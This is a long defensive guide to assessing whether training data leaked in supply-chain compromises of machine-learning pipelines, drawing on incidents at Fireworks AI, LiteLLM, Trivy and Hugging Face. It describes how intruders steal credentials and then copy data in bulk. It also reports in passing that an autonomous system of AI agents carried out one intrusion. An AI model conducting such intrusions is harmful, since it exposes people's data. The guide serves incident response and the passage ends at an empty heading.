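# Assessing whether training data was stolen in a supply-chain compromise of a machine-learning pipeline

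## What responders have to decide

A supply-chain compromise is an intrusion that arrives through something the victim trusts, such as a software package, build tool, dataset, model or supplier. If the victim trains machine-learning models, responders have to work out whether the intruder took the training data. Training data is any data used to fit a model, including the original text or images, examples for fine-tuning (further training an existing model on a narrower task), people's ratings of a model's answers, and user conversations that a company keeps for training.

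Much of this data is sensitive. Support conversations contain names and addresses, recordings of coding sessions can contain working passwords, and some of the data is commercially secret. When Mercor, a start-up that provides training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach in spring 2026, Fortune (2026) noted unconfirmed reports that the intruders might have obtained customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. Reports like these are hard to check because a thief copies the data and leaves the original in place, so responders have to work from permissions, logs and whatever evidence turns up elsewhere.

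They also have to do it more often than they used to. According to *Cloud Threat Highlights*, from the cloud-security company Wiz, supply-chain attacks made up about 25% of the significant incidents Wiz reported to its customers in the first half of 2026, up from about 10% six months earlier.

### The pipeline and the ways into it

A pipeline is the chain of systems that collects data, prepares it, trains a model on it and publishes the result. A company gathers raw records from its own products, from suppliers or from public collections. It cleans them, removes duplicates and splits them into many files, called shards, so that many machines can read in parallel. The shards usually sit in a bucket, a storage area rented from a cloud provider. A training job on rented machines then installs the software packages it needs, loads a base model, reads the shards and saves copies of the model's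 weights, called checkpoints. After testing, the company publishes one checkpoint as the finished model.

Every job runs under a role, a machine identity that determines what the job may read. Any code running inside the job can use that role. A malicious package in a training job can therefore read the training data without bypassing any access controls, because the job needs permission to read that data.

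Packages are the best-known way in. In December 2022 someone placed a malicious package called torchtriton on the public Python index, where it took the place of a genuine component of PyTorch, a standard library for training models. HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Threats* (2023) recounts that anyone who downloaded PyTorch's nightly test version for Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package, which collected secrets from the machine. Build tools are another way in. In March 2026 a criminal group calling itself TeamPCP put credential-stealing code into Trivy, a scanner that companies run in their build systems to find security flaws.

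Data and models can carry code too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July 2026 that began with a malicious dataset on the company's platform for sharing models and data. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads, one of them a loader that runs code supplied with the dataset. The intruder, an autonomous system of AI agents, gained a foothold on one processing machine, collected cloud credentials from there, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Some model file formats allow the same kind of attack. HiddenLayer demonstrated this on Amazon's machine-learning platform, using a hijacked model to steal training data from a badly configured storage bucket.

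The last way in is through a supplier that holds a customer's data or keys. Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies, suffered two breaches in October 2026, and several of its customers then had security incidents. One was Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Its report, *An update on our recent security incident*, traces the incident to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks.

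### Exposure, access and exfiltration

Exposure means the intruder could have read the data, access means the intruder did read it, and exfiltration means the intruder moved a copy outside the victim's control. News reports often use these terms interchangeably, but each requires different evidence.

Responders can establish exposure without a record of reads if they know what malicious code ran, under which role, and what that role could read. Unit 42, the incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, worked on a case in which an intruder explored a company's Amazon cloud account, waited almost a month and came back to do damage. The intruder could reach the storage buckets, but the company had switched on neither of the two kinds of logging that record reads of stored files. The investigation could therefore establish exposure, but not whether any data had left the buckets.

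To establish that someone accessed the data, responders need a record of reads, usually the object-read log, which lists each read of each stored file (cloud providers call these entries data events or data access logs). Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attacker's activity. It reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but did not say that any data had been copied out. It said it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

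To establish exfiltration, responders need evidence that the data reached someone outside. A flow log, which records who exchanged how many bytes with whom over a network, can supply it. So can the data itself, if someone else turns out to have it. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes such a case at Cursor. The key Cursor had issued to Fireworks gave access to a bucket of coding-agent traces that Cursor was permitted to use for training. A few traces contained unredacted credentials, which the attacker used to get further into Cursor's systems and plant a tampered extension in its marketplace. An attacker who logs in with a password from a trace almost certainly has that trace. The login is weaker evidence that the attacker took the rest of the bucket, so responders need other evidence to show how much was taken.

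In cloud storage, reading data is sometimes the same act as exfiltrating it, as when a machine outside the victim's network downloads a shard with a stolen key. If a hijacked job inside the network reads the shard instead, responders still have to determine whether the contents went any further.

### Keys first, data later

The payload, the part of a malicious package that does the harm, usually tries to steal credentials. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), a guide from Google's threat-intelligence and incident-response teams, reports that TeamPCP typically used its poisoned packages this way. Attackers probably choose credentials for practical reasons. A set of keys is a few kilobytes and fits into a single web request, so the payload can copy and send it within minutes. The payload also runs on thousands of machines whose layout its author has never seen, and a long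 upload from any of them might attract attention.

Any bulk theft comes later and looks quite different. Wiz's *Tracking TeamPCP* follows what happened to keys stolen through Trivy and the group's other compromises that March. Within hours, someone was testing them with TruffleHog, an openly available program that checks with the cloud provider whether a key still works. As early as 24 hours after the theft, the intruders were listing users, roles, databases and storage buckets in the victims' accounts. They then copied data in bulk from buckets, databases and stores of secrets. Most of this traffic came from rented servers and the exit points of a commercial VPN, which hides where a connection starts. One VPN address was active from 19 to 25 March.

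All of it went through valid logins, so the storage service received permitted requests made with a genuine key. Uber, another Fireworks customer, had the same problem in October, when an attacker used the supplier's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data. According to David, Uber's alerts never fired. Theft can sometimes be detected because the stolen key is used from a different machine. In one case from Wiz, a label in the cloud logs showed that keys taken from a Linux server were being used from a machine running Windows.

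Removing the package stops further infections, but the stolen keys keep working until someone revokes them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes an October 2026 case in which the malicious version was online for about two hours and the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins within about four and a half hours of the upload. Wiz also saw access tokens stolen in May reused weeks later, by what it believes were different groups, in break-ins aimed at data theft. Responders therefore have to examine the whole exposure window, which runs from the first run of the malicious code to the moment the last stolen credential stopped working.

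The pattern has exceptions. HiddenLayer's hijacked model took the data directly, with no second visit, so responders still have to check what the payload itself sent out. Many stolen keys also never lead to data theft. The October attacker was checking which AI models each account could use, which fits a trade in stolen computing. When North Korean hackers poisoned axios, a popular JavaScript package, in March 2026, the payload opened a back door but didn't steal anything automatically, and Wiz saw wide infection but little follow-up. Wiz's cases are good evidence for the order of events but much weaker evidence for how often bulk theft follows, because they come from victims it was already watching or helping.

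### What makes training data a hard case

A hypothetical firm fine-tunes a model on 6 million support conversations. The dataset takes up 240 GB, split into 480 shards of 500 MB, so each shard holds about 12,500 conversations. A poisoned package ran in the firm's training job and stole the job's credentials, which worked for 72 hours. On a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could have downloaded the whole dataset in 32 minutes, well within that window.

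If the thief copied the whole dataset once, any object-read log the firm kept would show 480 reads totaling 240 GB. One ordinary pass of the training job produces the same figures, and training jobs commonly make several passes. An account that reads every record in an afternoon would raise an alarm in most company databases, but it is normal here. Because the volume of reading reveals very little about whether data was stolen, responders have to look at who read the data, from where, and when.

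Training data also exists in many copies. Engineers keep the raw export as well as the cleaned version, training machines hold temporary copies, and suppliers receive extracts for labelling or analysis. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had sent AI chat transcripts to Fireworks for a model there to categorize. After the breach, Notion depended on Fireworks to say what the intruders had reached, and the answer changed within a week. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks reported on 2 November that a small set of data had been accessed, in which Notion found only synthetic test data. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved. The final set, confirmed by Fireworks on 8 November, included customers' chat transcripts.

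Companies often delete the machines used for a run as soon as it ends. This saves money and follows standard security advice. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend build machines that disappear after a single task, so that an intruder cannot linger on them. The advice is sound, but deleting a machine also deprives investigators of its memory, its temporary files and any local trace of what the payload did, unless someone has arranged to send the records elsewhere first.

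### Four possible verdicts

An assessment can end in one of four ways. The clearest is confirmed exfiltration, where responders have direct evidence that data left, as Cursor did when an attacker used credentials from its traces. A careful finding also includes how much of the data that evidence covers.

"Access confirmed, removal unknown" is the right verdict when the records show that an intruder read the data but don't show where the data went next. Hugging Face reported this kind of finding about its internal datasets in July.

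The verdict is undetermined when the intruder could have reached the data but the records that would show whether it was taken are missing or don't cover the whole exposure window. Unit 42's case belongs here, as would a case that rests only on a thief's claim. The extortion gang Lapsus$ made such a claim after the Mercor breach, saying it had hundreds of gigabytes of the company's data, and Mercor did not immediately respond to The Record's questions about it. Companies understandably dislike this verdict because it worries customers, perhaps needlessly.

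The remaining verdict is a supported negative finding, a conclusion that the data did not leave. It needs records that cover every copy for the whole exposure window and would have shown a theft if one had happened. Because almost any log can miss a very small theft, the finding should also state the detection floor, the smallest theft the records would reveal.

"We have no evidence that data left" is a much weaker statement, though the two are easy to confuse. In October, Fireworks said in its first notice that it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets or training data. On 9 November it reported that the same breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (quoted in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). The October statement may well have been true when Fireworks made it,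 but it described only what the investigation had found by then. A customer who took it as an all-clear would have been mistaken until the November notice.

Even the November notice left room for confusion about whether data was taken. David writes that the attacker "reached" the datasets, while Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, writes that criminals "stole" AI-specific data. "Reached" can mean access alone, while "stole" means exfiltration, and a customer needs to know which happened when deciding what to tell its own users.

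One incident can also produce several verdicts, because each applies to a particular copy of a particular dataset. In July Hugging Face had confirmed access to some internal datasets but had not yet determined whether customers' data was affected. On the first morning, the example company can establish only exposure, because the payload ran under a role that could read all 480 shards. Its verdict is undetermined until someone has gone through the logs.

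## Finding every copy of the training data

Each log covers only one store, so responders should list every copy of the data before they read any logs. If the example company finds nothing unusual in the object-read log of its main bucket, it has some evidence about the 480 shards there, but none about the tokenized copy on a shared disk, the rows an analyst printed in a notebook or the extract that went to a labelling firm. Because some logs expire within a week, one person should export them while another builds the list.

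Responders can start with the job that ran the malicious code. Its configuration lists the files it loaded, which they can trace back to the raw records and forward to everything the job wrote. Many copies appear in no configuration because engineers make them by hand for a quick test and then forget them. Responders can find some of these by searching storage accounts for folders that match the dataset's size (about 240 GB for the example company) or file count (exactly 480), and more by asking the people who worked with the data. Supplier invoices can also reveal a labelling contract that nobody on the engineering team thought to mention.

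Each entry should give the copy's location, owner, size and version, the dates it appeared and disappeared, who could read it, and what would have recorded a read.

### Copies inside the company

The source bucket holds the raw export, which is usually the most sensitive copy because it still contains what the cleaning step removed, such as names, card numbers and abusive messages. If the training job had no permission to read the raw export, that copy may be safer than the cleaned one.

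A versioned dataset store keeps earlier states of the data so that a team can repeat an old training run. Deleting a file there often only hides it. In a versioned Amazon bucket, for example, an ordinary deletion marks the file as deleted, but anyone with permission to read old versions can still read it. Customer conversations that the company deleted in August may therefore still be in the July version.

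Tokenized shards are easy to overlook because they don't look like text, and searching them for a customer's name finds nothing. Models read text as tokens, numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word, and many teams convert their data once and store the result. A thief can turn the tokens back into text with the tokenizer, the conversion program that developers usually publish alongside an open model. The size of a transfer is a poor guide to which copy a thief took. English text runs to about four characters per token, so the example company's 240 GB comes to roughly 60 billion tokens. Those tokens take up 120 GB at two bytes each, or 240 GB at the four bytes each that models with large vocabularies need. Compression could also shrink the plain text to perhaps a third of its size.

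Training machines often have their own copies of the data, because loading software saves it to a local disk to make later passes faster. Malicious code on the machine can read that cache without accessing the bucket, so the bucket's log doesn't record the theft. The disk stores a last-access time for each file, but Linux systems commonly update it no more than about once a day, and the training job's own reads also update it.

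Other copies are small but much easier to reach. A notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, stores whatever the code printed. The data-analysis library pandas prints the first five and last five rows of a large table by default, so an analyst who displays such a table and saves the notebook to a shared code repository exposes ten records to everyone who can read the repository.

Experiment trackers, services that record the settings and results of each training run, can hold far more. Teams log sample inputs and outputs there to see whether the model is improving. If the example company logged 20 conversations at each of 500 points in a run, its tracker would hold 10,000 conversations, almost as many as a shard. The tracker's access key is often stored in the training job's settings, which a credential-stealing payload searches first.

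Evaluation sets, which a team holds back to test the model, usually come from the same conversations as the training data, so stealing them harms the same people even though they are not strictly training data. A competitor could also learn from them how the company measures quality, and would often get answers that someone has checked by hand.

A container image packages the software and files that a job needs to start. Engineers sometimes copy a data sample into the image so that tests can run without a network connection. An image consists of layers, and if a later layer deletes a file, the file remains in the earlier layer and anyone who downloads the image can recover it.

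Backups and disk snapshots can contain the whole dataset as it stood on a given day. A thief with sufficient permissions can share a snapshot with an outside cloud account and read it there. The victim's logs then record the sharing action but no reads of individual files.

The table adds the copies that suppliers hold. Its retention times are defaults or common settings and differ between products and subscription plans, so responders should check the actual setting on each account.

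| Copy | What records a read | How long the record usually lasts | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source bucket | Object-read log, if someone switched it on | 30 days by default on Google Cloud; on Amazon, until the company deletes the log files | Everything, including fields that cleaning removed |
| Versioned dataset store | Object-read log of the underlying bucket | As above | The current data and older versions, including "deleted" records |
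| Tokenized shards | Object-read log in a bucket; often nothing on a shared disk | As above, or no record at all | The full text, after decoding |
| Cache on a training machine | Last-access times at best | Until someone deletes the machine | Up to the whole dataset, ready to use |
| Notebook outputs | Repository's record of downloads | Seven days for clone records on GitHub's enterprise service | A few records, plus code that names the location of the rest |
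| Experiment tracker | Tracker's audit log, if the plan includes one | Weeks to a year, depending on the vendor | Hundreds or thousands of sample records |
| Evaluation set | Log of whichever store holds it | Same as that store | A small, carefully checked set with answers |
| Container image | Registry's record of downloads | 90 days in Amazon's standard event history | Any files inside, including ones a later layer deleted |
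| Backup or snapshot | Management log entry for a restore, copy or share | 90 days on Amazon, 400 on Google Cloud | The full dataset on a past date |
| Labelling firm | The firm's storage log and its record of who opened which task | Whatever the contract or the firm's settings provide | Readable text with people's judgments attached |
| Fine-tuning provider | The provider's storage log | Whatever the contract or the provider's settings provide | Training files, and checkpoints that may reveal some of their data |

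At the example company, the payload ran on a training machine that held a cached copy of the data, one of the copies in the table with the poorest access records. Even a complete log of object reads from the bucket can't rule out theft of the cached copy. The company has to rely on network records, which show whether the machine sent anything out.

### Which version was there

Responders also need to know what each place on the list contained during the exposure window, because datasets change. A team may have added a new customer's records last week, or removed passwords the day after the theft.

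Lineage records help find copies of the training data because they link each dataset to the inputs, code and job that produced it, and each training run to the dataset it loaded. Some companies use a dedicated tool to keep these records. In others, someone has to piece the lineage together from configuration files, the code repository's history and the experiment tracker.

Lineage shows which version should have been in place, and hashes can confirm that it was. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. A careful team stores each dataset version with a manifest that lists every shard and its size and hash. The hash of the manifest itself identifies the whole version, and the training job can write it into its run record.

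A version of the dataset was present in a store during the exposure window if it was there at any point in that window. Suppose that 30 hours into its 72-hour window the example company replaced its dataset, version A, with version B, from which it had stripped card numbers. The run record shows that the poisoned job loaded version A. A thief could still have taken version A from the bucket at hour 50 if the bucket kept old versions and the stolen role could read them. Amazon requires a separate permission to read old versions, and a broad grant of all read actions includes it. If both conditions held, version A was exposed for the full 72 hours. Otherwise, its exposure in the bucket ended at hour 30, although the cache on the training machine may have held it for longer.

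Responders can then hash the surviving files and compare the results with the manifest. At 500 MB per second, this takes one second for each of the company's shards and eight minutes for the whole set. The check adds 480 reads to the log that investigators are about to examine, so whoever runs it should use a separate role and write down the time.

Investigators should also compute the hashes themselves. The identifier that Amazon's storage service shows for a large file can depend on how the uploading program split the file, so two identical 500 MB shards may have different identifiers.

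A file's hash changes when someone reshuffles its records, even if every record is unchanged. Hashing each conversation separately solves this and lets responders recognize a partial copy. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 6 million conversations take up only 192 MB. If the company also stores which customer each record came from, responders can tell whom a theft would affect. The hashes should include a secret key, because otherwise anyone who obtained them could test guesses about short or predictable records.

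Lineage records have two weaknesses as evidence. They omit copies that people made by hand, so investigators still need to search the storage accounts. The training job's role can also often write to the lineage store, so an intruder with that role could have altered the records. Comparing them with a backup or the code repository's history would reveal most changes. If no manifest exists, file dates and old training logs may still help identify which version of the data a job used, since many jobs print the number of records they load and two versions rarely have the same count.

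### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

A company can list every file it sends to a supplier, but the supplier's logs record what happened to those files afterwards. The October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers, show how much can depend on those logs.

On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without authorization. According to David, the intruder had gained access to the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts, including the keys and tokens customers had stored there. Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October, reporting no evidence of access to datasets or training data. Fireworks has not said how the intruder obtained the internal credentials.

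The second intrusion began on 23 October, when someone attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, Greig reports, the intruder used that provider to reach the machines and run an unauthorized workload, which affected more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose article Claims Journal carried, that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. A file count is a weak measure of data volume, since all 6 million of the example company's conversations fit into 480 files.

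Fireworks added datasets to the list of data the intruder had reached in its update of 9 November, a month after the first bulletin. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, the intruder had reached billing details and the names, descriptions and creation dates of stored resources. For a few customers, the intruder had also reached secrets, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights. Even the names and descriptions could matter to a company with a secret project. Fireworks said that its investigation was continuing and might find further effects.

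Press accounts differ on which intrusion reached the datasets. Claims Journal attributes it to the early October breach, while Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, attributes it to the breach of 24 October. If a company uploaded its fine-tuning data on 15 October, the first account suggests the data arrived too late to be stolen, but under the second it was at risk. That company would need to ask Fireworks which data stores the intruder read, and when.

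### Notion

According to Notion's timeline, the scope grew from synthetic test data on 2 November to possible customer data on 6 November and a final affected dataset on 8 November. By the morning of 3 November Notion had disconnected its systems from Fireworks, and on 4 November it deleted all its data there. It contacted affected customers on 9 November.

The safe conclusion on 2 November was that one dataset contained only test data and that the status of everything else at Fireworks was unknown.

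Deleting the data on 4 November was understandable, because it removed whatever an intruder might still reach. But deletion can also destroy evidence needed to answer later questions, and the scope widened two days later. Notion doesn't mention taking a copy first. It is safer to cut the connection, save the files along with their hashes and the supplier's list of what it stores, and then delete the data.

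Notion analysed the dataset that Fireworks gave it on 8 November and learned what the thief had obtained. The dataset contained chat transcripts from Insights, a feature that helps customers see how they use Notion's AI. For the vast majority of affected workspaces (the shared accounts in which teams keep their documents), the transcripts had no label showing who had written them or which workspace they came from. Removing such labels protects people because a thief can't easily tell whose chat is whose, but it can also make it harder for the victim to work out whom to warn. A private list of record hashes helps with this. Notion contacted customers from fewer than 1% of its workspaces, gave them a way to review the affected data, and advised them to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat.

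On the help page that Cornelißen quotes, Notion says Fireworks had promised by contract to keep no data, so the transcripts should not have been there. Notion says it learned during the investigation that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Fireworks said on 9 November that several of its products keep no data by default and that it had no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs, as 杨 reports. Both statements could be true if Notion's classification jobs ran through a product or setting that the default didn't cover, but neither company has publicly explained the difference. A supplier that has promised to keep no data still belongs in the inventory until someone has checked what it stores.

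### Uber and Cursor

According to David, the intruder used Fireworks' own credentials on 7 October to read Uber's data in a cloud storage environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Fireworks told Uber two days later. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026) reports that Uber cut its data connections to Fireworks and found on 13 October that the intruder had accessed personal information. Uber's notice to those affected is dated 10 November.

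Uber confirmed the access four days after the warning. This may be because it had its own records for an environment it had built, though its notice doesn't describe the evidence. Uber's own alerts had missed the theft. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026), the intruder took names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers, and Uber notified 149,346 people. Uber had found no misuse of the data when it issued its notice.

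Nobody has publicly established that the Uber drivers' licence details stolen via Fireworks AI were training data. Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, notes that it is unclear why a company that runs AI models held them. An inventory that recorded the purpose of each shared dataset would have raised this question earlier.

The key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks gave access to one of Cursor's own storage buckets, and Cursor explicitly says the attacker used the key to copy data. The bucket held coding-agent traces, mostly from 2025, that Cursor kept for offline analysis. Fewer than 0.05% of users had traces exposed, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials exposed in them. Even so, the exposed data let the attacker get into other business tools that Cursor used.

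The attacker found summaries of some coding-agent conversations in those tools, along with support emails and credentials that users had sent to the support team. Such summaries can reveal much of what a conversation contained, but they are easy to leave off an inventory because they sit outside the training pipeline.

Cursor wrote that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". It has since cut off Fireworks' access to all shared datasets. It has also restricted credentials to work only from their intended location, where its service providers allow it. Such a restriction would have made the stolen key much less useful from the attacker's own machine.

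All three incidents came after the misuse of Fireworks' credentials began, and all three companies point to Fireworks, but David observes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused them. Responders at one customer therefore can't assume that another customer's dates apply to their own incident.

### What to demand from a supplier

The first request should be for the raw object-level logs from every store that held the customer's files, covering the whole exposure window. Each entry should show the time, the file and its version, the number of bytes, the identity that read it and the source address. The export has to include reads by the supplier's staff and services. If the supplier filters the log to the customer's key, it will omit a theft like the one at Uber, where the intruder used the supplier's credentials. The supplier should also state when logging began and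 whether it ever stopped.

Customers should also ask for a copy of the affected files. A supplier can see the name of a file that someone read, but may not know that it contains real chats rather than test data. Notion could tell the difference because it had the files. A copy also lets the customer compare hashes with its manifest to find out which version the thief saw. Customers shouldn't count on downloading the files themselves, since 杨 reports that Fireworks temporarily switched off self-service dataset uploads and downloads after the breach.

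Suppliers are likely to resist the remaining demand, that they give the basis for every statement about scope. "These files were affected" might mean that a log shows an intruder reading them, that investigators recovered them from the intruder's server, or that they were on a machine the intruder controlled. A log of reads may miss files on machines that kept no log, a recovered server may hold only part of what the intruder took, and a list of everything on a machine may include files the intruder never touched. A supplier that reports "no evidence of access" should also state which systems and dates investigators checked and which they could not.

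If the example company had sent its 480 shards to a supplier, the supplier might usefully report that one service account read 12 of them on a given night from an outside address, that logging on that store was complete, and that three more shards had been on a development machine that did not log reads. The company could then confirm access to 12 shards, or about 150,000 conversations, and mark the other three as undetermined. It could not reach either finding if the supplier said only that the incident affected "a limited amount of data."

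A supplier's statement may also cover one kind of harm but not another. In July, Hugging Face reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform. That was useful to people who download them, but a customer with a private dataset there still needed to know whether anyone had copied it.

The same requests apply to the supplier's own suppliers. Fireworks' customers had a contract with Fireworks, but the October intruder came in through a cloud provider that many of them had probably never heard of. An inventory should therefore cover a supplier's development and production machines and name the companies that host them. If a supplier can't or won't produce its records, the verdict for its copy stays undetermined, even if the customer's own logs show no sign of theft.

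## Preserving evidence and establishing what the malicious code could reach

While one person lists the copies of the data, others have to save evidence that could disappear within hours. They do this by stopping automatic deletion, capturing memory and disks, and exporting the logs. When training data is at risk, they usually have to start revoking the stolen credentials much sooner than in the textbook order, which puts revocation after all of these steps.

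### The first hours

Investigators should first pause every rule that automatically deletes machines, job records or log entries. This takes a few minutes. Machines rented at a discount are the most urgent to preserve, because the cloud provider can reclaim them at short notice (two minutes on Amazon).

The next step is to capture memory, which is lost when a machine loses power. Memory may hold the unpacked payload, the credentials the payload found, and any code it downloaded. Training machines have a lot of memory, and saving one terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes.

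Cached training data often sits on fast local disks that the provider wipes when the machine stops. The provider's snapshot tool doesn't cover these disks, so responders have to copy them while the machine is still running. Responders can copy most other disks a little later.

Logs should go to an account that none of the stolen credentials can reach, because intruders delete records. In October 2026 an intruder took over the release system of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets programs use many companies' AI models, to publish a poisoned version. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the intruder ran two jobs on 10 October to steal engineers' access tokens and deleted both jobs' records within minutes. On 21 October the intruder deleted the release jobs' records about 14 minutes after the poisoned package appeared.

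Victims can also destroy evidence by following published advice too literally. After an earlier compromise in March, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) told users who found the malicious file `litellm_init.pth` to remove it immediately, and only then mentioned preserving evidence. It is better to copy the file first. The same page recommends checking the installed version with `pip show litellm`. In one of the two bad versions, the malicious code ran whenever Python started, and pip is a Python program, so the check could have run the payload again. Responders can read the version from the folder names on a captured disk without starting Python.

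### Evidence or speed

Investigators have much less reason to leave stolen credentials working after a poisoned package than when a spy has been inside a network for months. Some prefer to wait because revoking credentials alerts the intruder, who may then delete traces or switch to a credential that responders haven't found. But news of a poisoned package is public within hours, and the thief already expects victims to change their keys. Waiting also gives the thief time to take the data, and in the example, the thief needs only 32 minutes to download the company's whole dataset.

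Revocation also destroys very little evidence. It takes place in the cloud provider's identity system, so the infected machine's memory and disks stay as they were. If the thief tries a revoked key again, the refused attempt may even add an entry to the logs. Responders should disable a key rather than delete it, since the provider's note of when someone last used it may disappear along with the key. The steps that really do destroy evidence are restarting the machine, deleting the malicious files and rebuilding the system. All of these can wait once the machine is isolated, meaning that it is still running but cut off from the network. (On Amazon, a change to the machine's firewall rules can leave open connections running until they time out, so responders should check that the traffic has actually stopped.)

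One responder can disable keys while a second captures memory and a third exports logs. The order matters in only two places. The team has to pause automatic repairs before isolating a machine, because many clusters treat an unreachable machine as broken and replace it. It also has to isolate the machine before putting new credentials on it, or the malicious code may steal those as well. A responder working alone should pause deletion, revoke the keys, isolate the machine and then capture it.

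Revoking keys quickly disrupts work and may stop a training run after days of expensive computing. A hurried team may also miss a key, which is more dangerous because missed keys led to both LiteLLM compromises.

The March compromise began with Trivy, the security scanner that TeamPCP had poisoned. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, said the attackers had kept their access because an earlier change of credentials was incomplete, The Hacker News reported in August. On 19 March they redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a Trivy component to malicious code. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build system. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), this exposed a token for publishing on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and malicious releases of LiteLLM followed.

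The October compromise began with one of LiteLLM's own keys. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, the project's root-cause analysis, write that on 27 May someone accidentally published the master key for an internal system that runs AI agents. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and put the key on a list for revocation, but nobody revoked it. An intruder used it on 10 October, 136 days after it was published. A list of keys to revoke should therefore have a column for when someone tested the old key and the system rejected it.

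### Finding the jobs that ran the bad version

A training job can install a malicious package that nobody chose, because packages depend on other packages and an installer usually takes the newest release when no version is fixed. The two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, were on PyPI for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Any job that installed an agent framework in that time could have received one of them.

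Responders can start with the project's lock file, which lists the exact version, and often the hash, of every package the project needs. If the installer enforced a lock file from before 24 March, the job can't have received the bad release. Responders need the lock file as it stood when the job ran, because an engineer may have updated it afterwards. They should also confirm that the job used it, because an extra install command in a start-up script can bypass it.

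Installer logs record what the installer did. LiteLLM published user-contributed scripts that search the logs of a company's build jobs for the two compromised versions. The scripts are useful, but they could easily miss an affected install. As published, they cover only 08:00 to 12:44 UTC on the day they are run, while LiteLLM's guidance treats installs up to 16:00 on 24 March as suspect. If a job's log has expired, the scripts skip the job and can still report "No matches found." They also look for the package name followed by a single hyphen or equals sign, which matches pip's usual messages. The popular installer uv prints two equals signs, so the scripts would miss its installs.

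Many companies download packages through a mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of public packages. Its log lists which machine fetched which file and when, including machines that no longer exist. Even if the log shows no download of the malicious release, a machine may have installed it from its own cache or directly from PyPI. The mirror may also keep serving the release after PyPI has removed it, so responders should block it there and keep one copy for analysis where no installer can find it.

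Responders need to search container images separately. People usually request an image by its tag, a label such as "latest" that the publisher can move to a different image at any time. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 21 October four tags, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to infected LiteLLM images until 14:20 UTC. LiteLLM then removed the tags or moved them to clean images, so looking up "latest" the next day would not have revealed the infection. Clusters generally record the digest of each image they start. A digest is a hash of the image itself and can't be moved to another image, so responders can compare the recorded digests with those of the infected images.

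A search that worked for one incident can fail for the next. In March the official LiteLLM image was safe because its builders had pinned the version of every package in it, so a company that used only that image could stop looking. In October the image was infected. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a signature check wouldn't have caught it. Jensen and Wang warn that some of the project's early status updates were wrong or incomplete. Responders should repeat their search whenever the publisher corrects the list of affected versions or times.

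### Downloaded, installed, executed

A downloaded package is a file on a disk, and an installed package has been unpacked where programs can load it. In either case, no data can be stolen until a program runs the malicious code. Martin reports Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads for the October release. That figure probably includes downloads by mirrors and security scanners, and repeated downloads by build jobs, so it is a poor guide to how many machines ran the malicious code.

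Whether the malicious code ran after installation depends on what triggers it. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that both versions of the March malware had malicious code in LiteLLM's proxy module, which runs when a program loads that module. Version 1.82.8 also had the file `litellm_init.pth`, which runs whenever Python starts, even if the program never uses LiteLLM. PyPI's description is less precise, saying only that the malware runs on install.

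If a training job had version 1.82.7 installed but never loaded the proxy module, the payload probably never ran. If it had 1.82.8, responders should assume the payload ran, because the training program is almost certainly written in Python. The October release behaved like 1.82.8. The torchtriton package of December 2022, which replaced a component of PyTorch, was more like 1.82.7 because its malicious program ran only when some code loaded the component, which PyTorch didn't do by default.

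Direct signs that the malicious code ran are harder to find. Python keeps compiled copies of the files it loads, but pip normally creates these copies during installation, so finding one proves little. Crashes can be more informative. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how an engineer named McMahon discovered the March attack when his machine ran out of memory. The payload had started a new Python process, which triggered the payload again, and the cycle repeated. A job that ran out of memory on 24 March therefore deserves a closer look, although training jobs often run out of memory for ordinary reasons. Records of started processes are better evidence, if the company kept them.

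When the records don't show whether an installed package ran, responders should assume it did if its trigger was likely to have occurred. Changing some keys unnecessarily is better than leaving a thief with working ones.

### What the payload's code can settle

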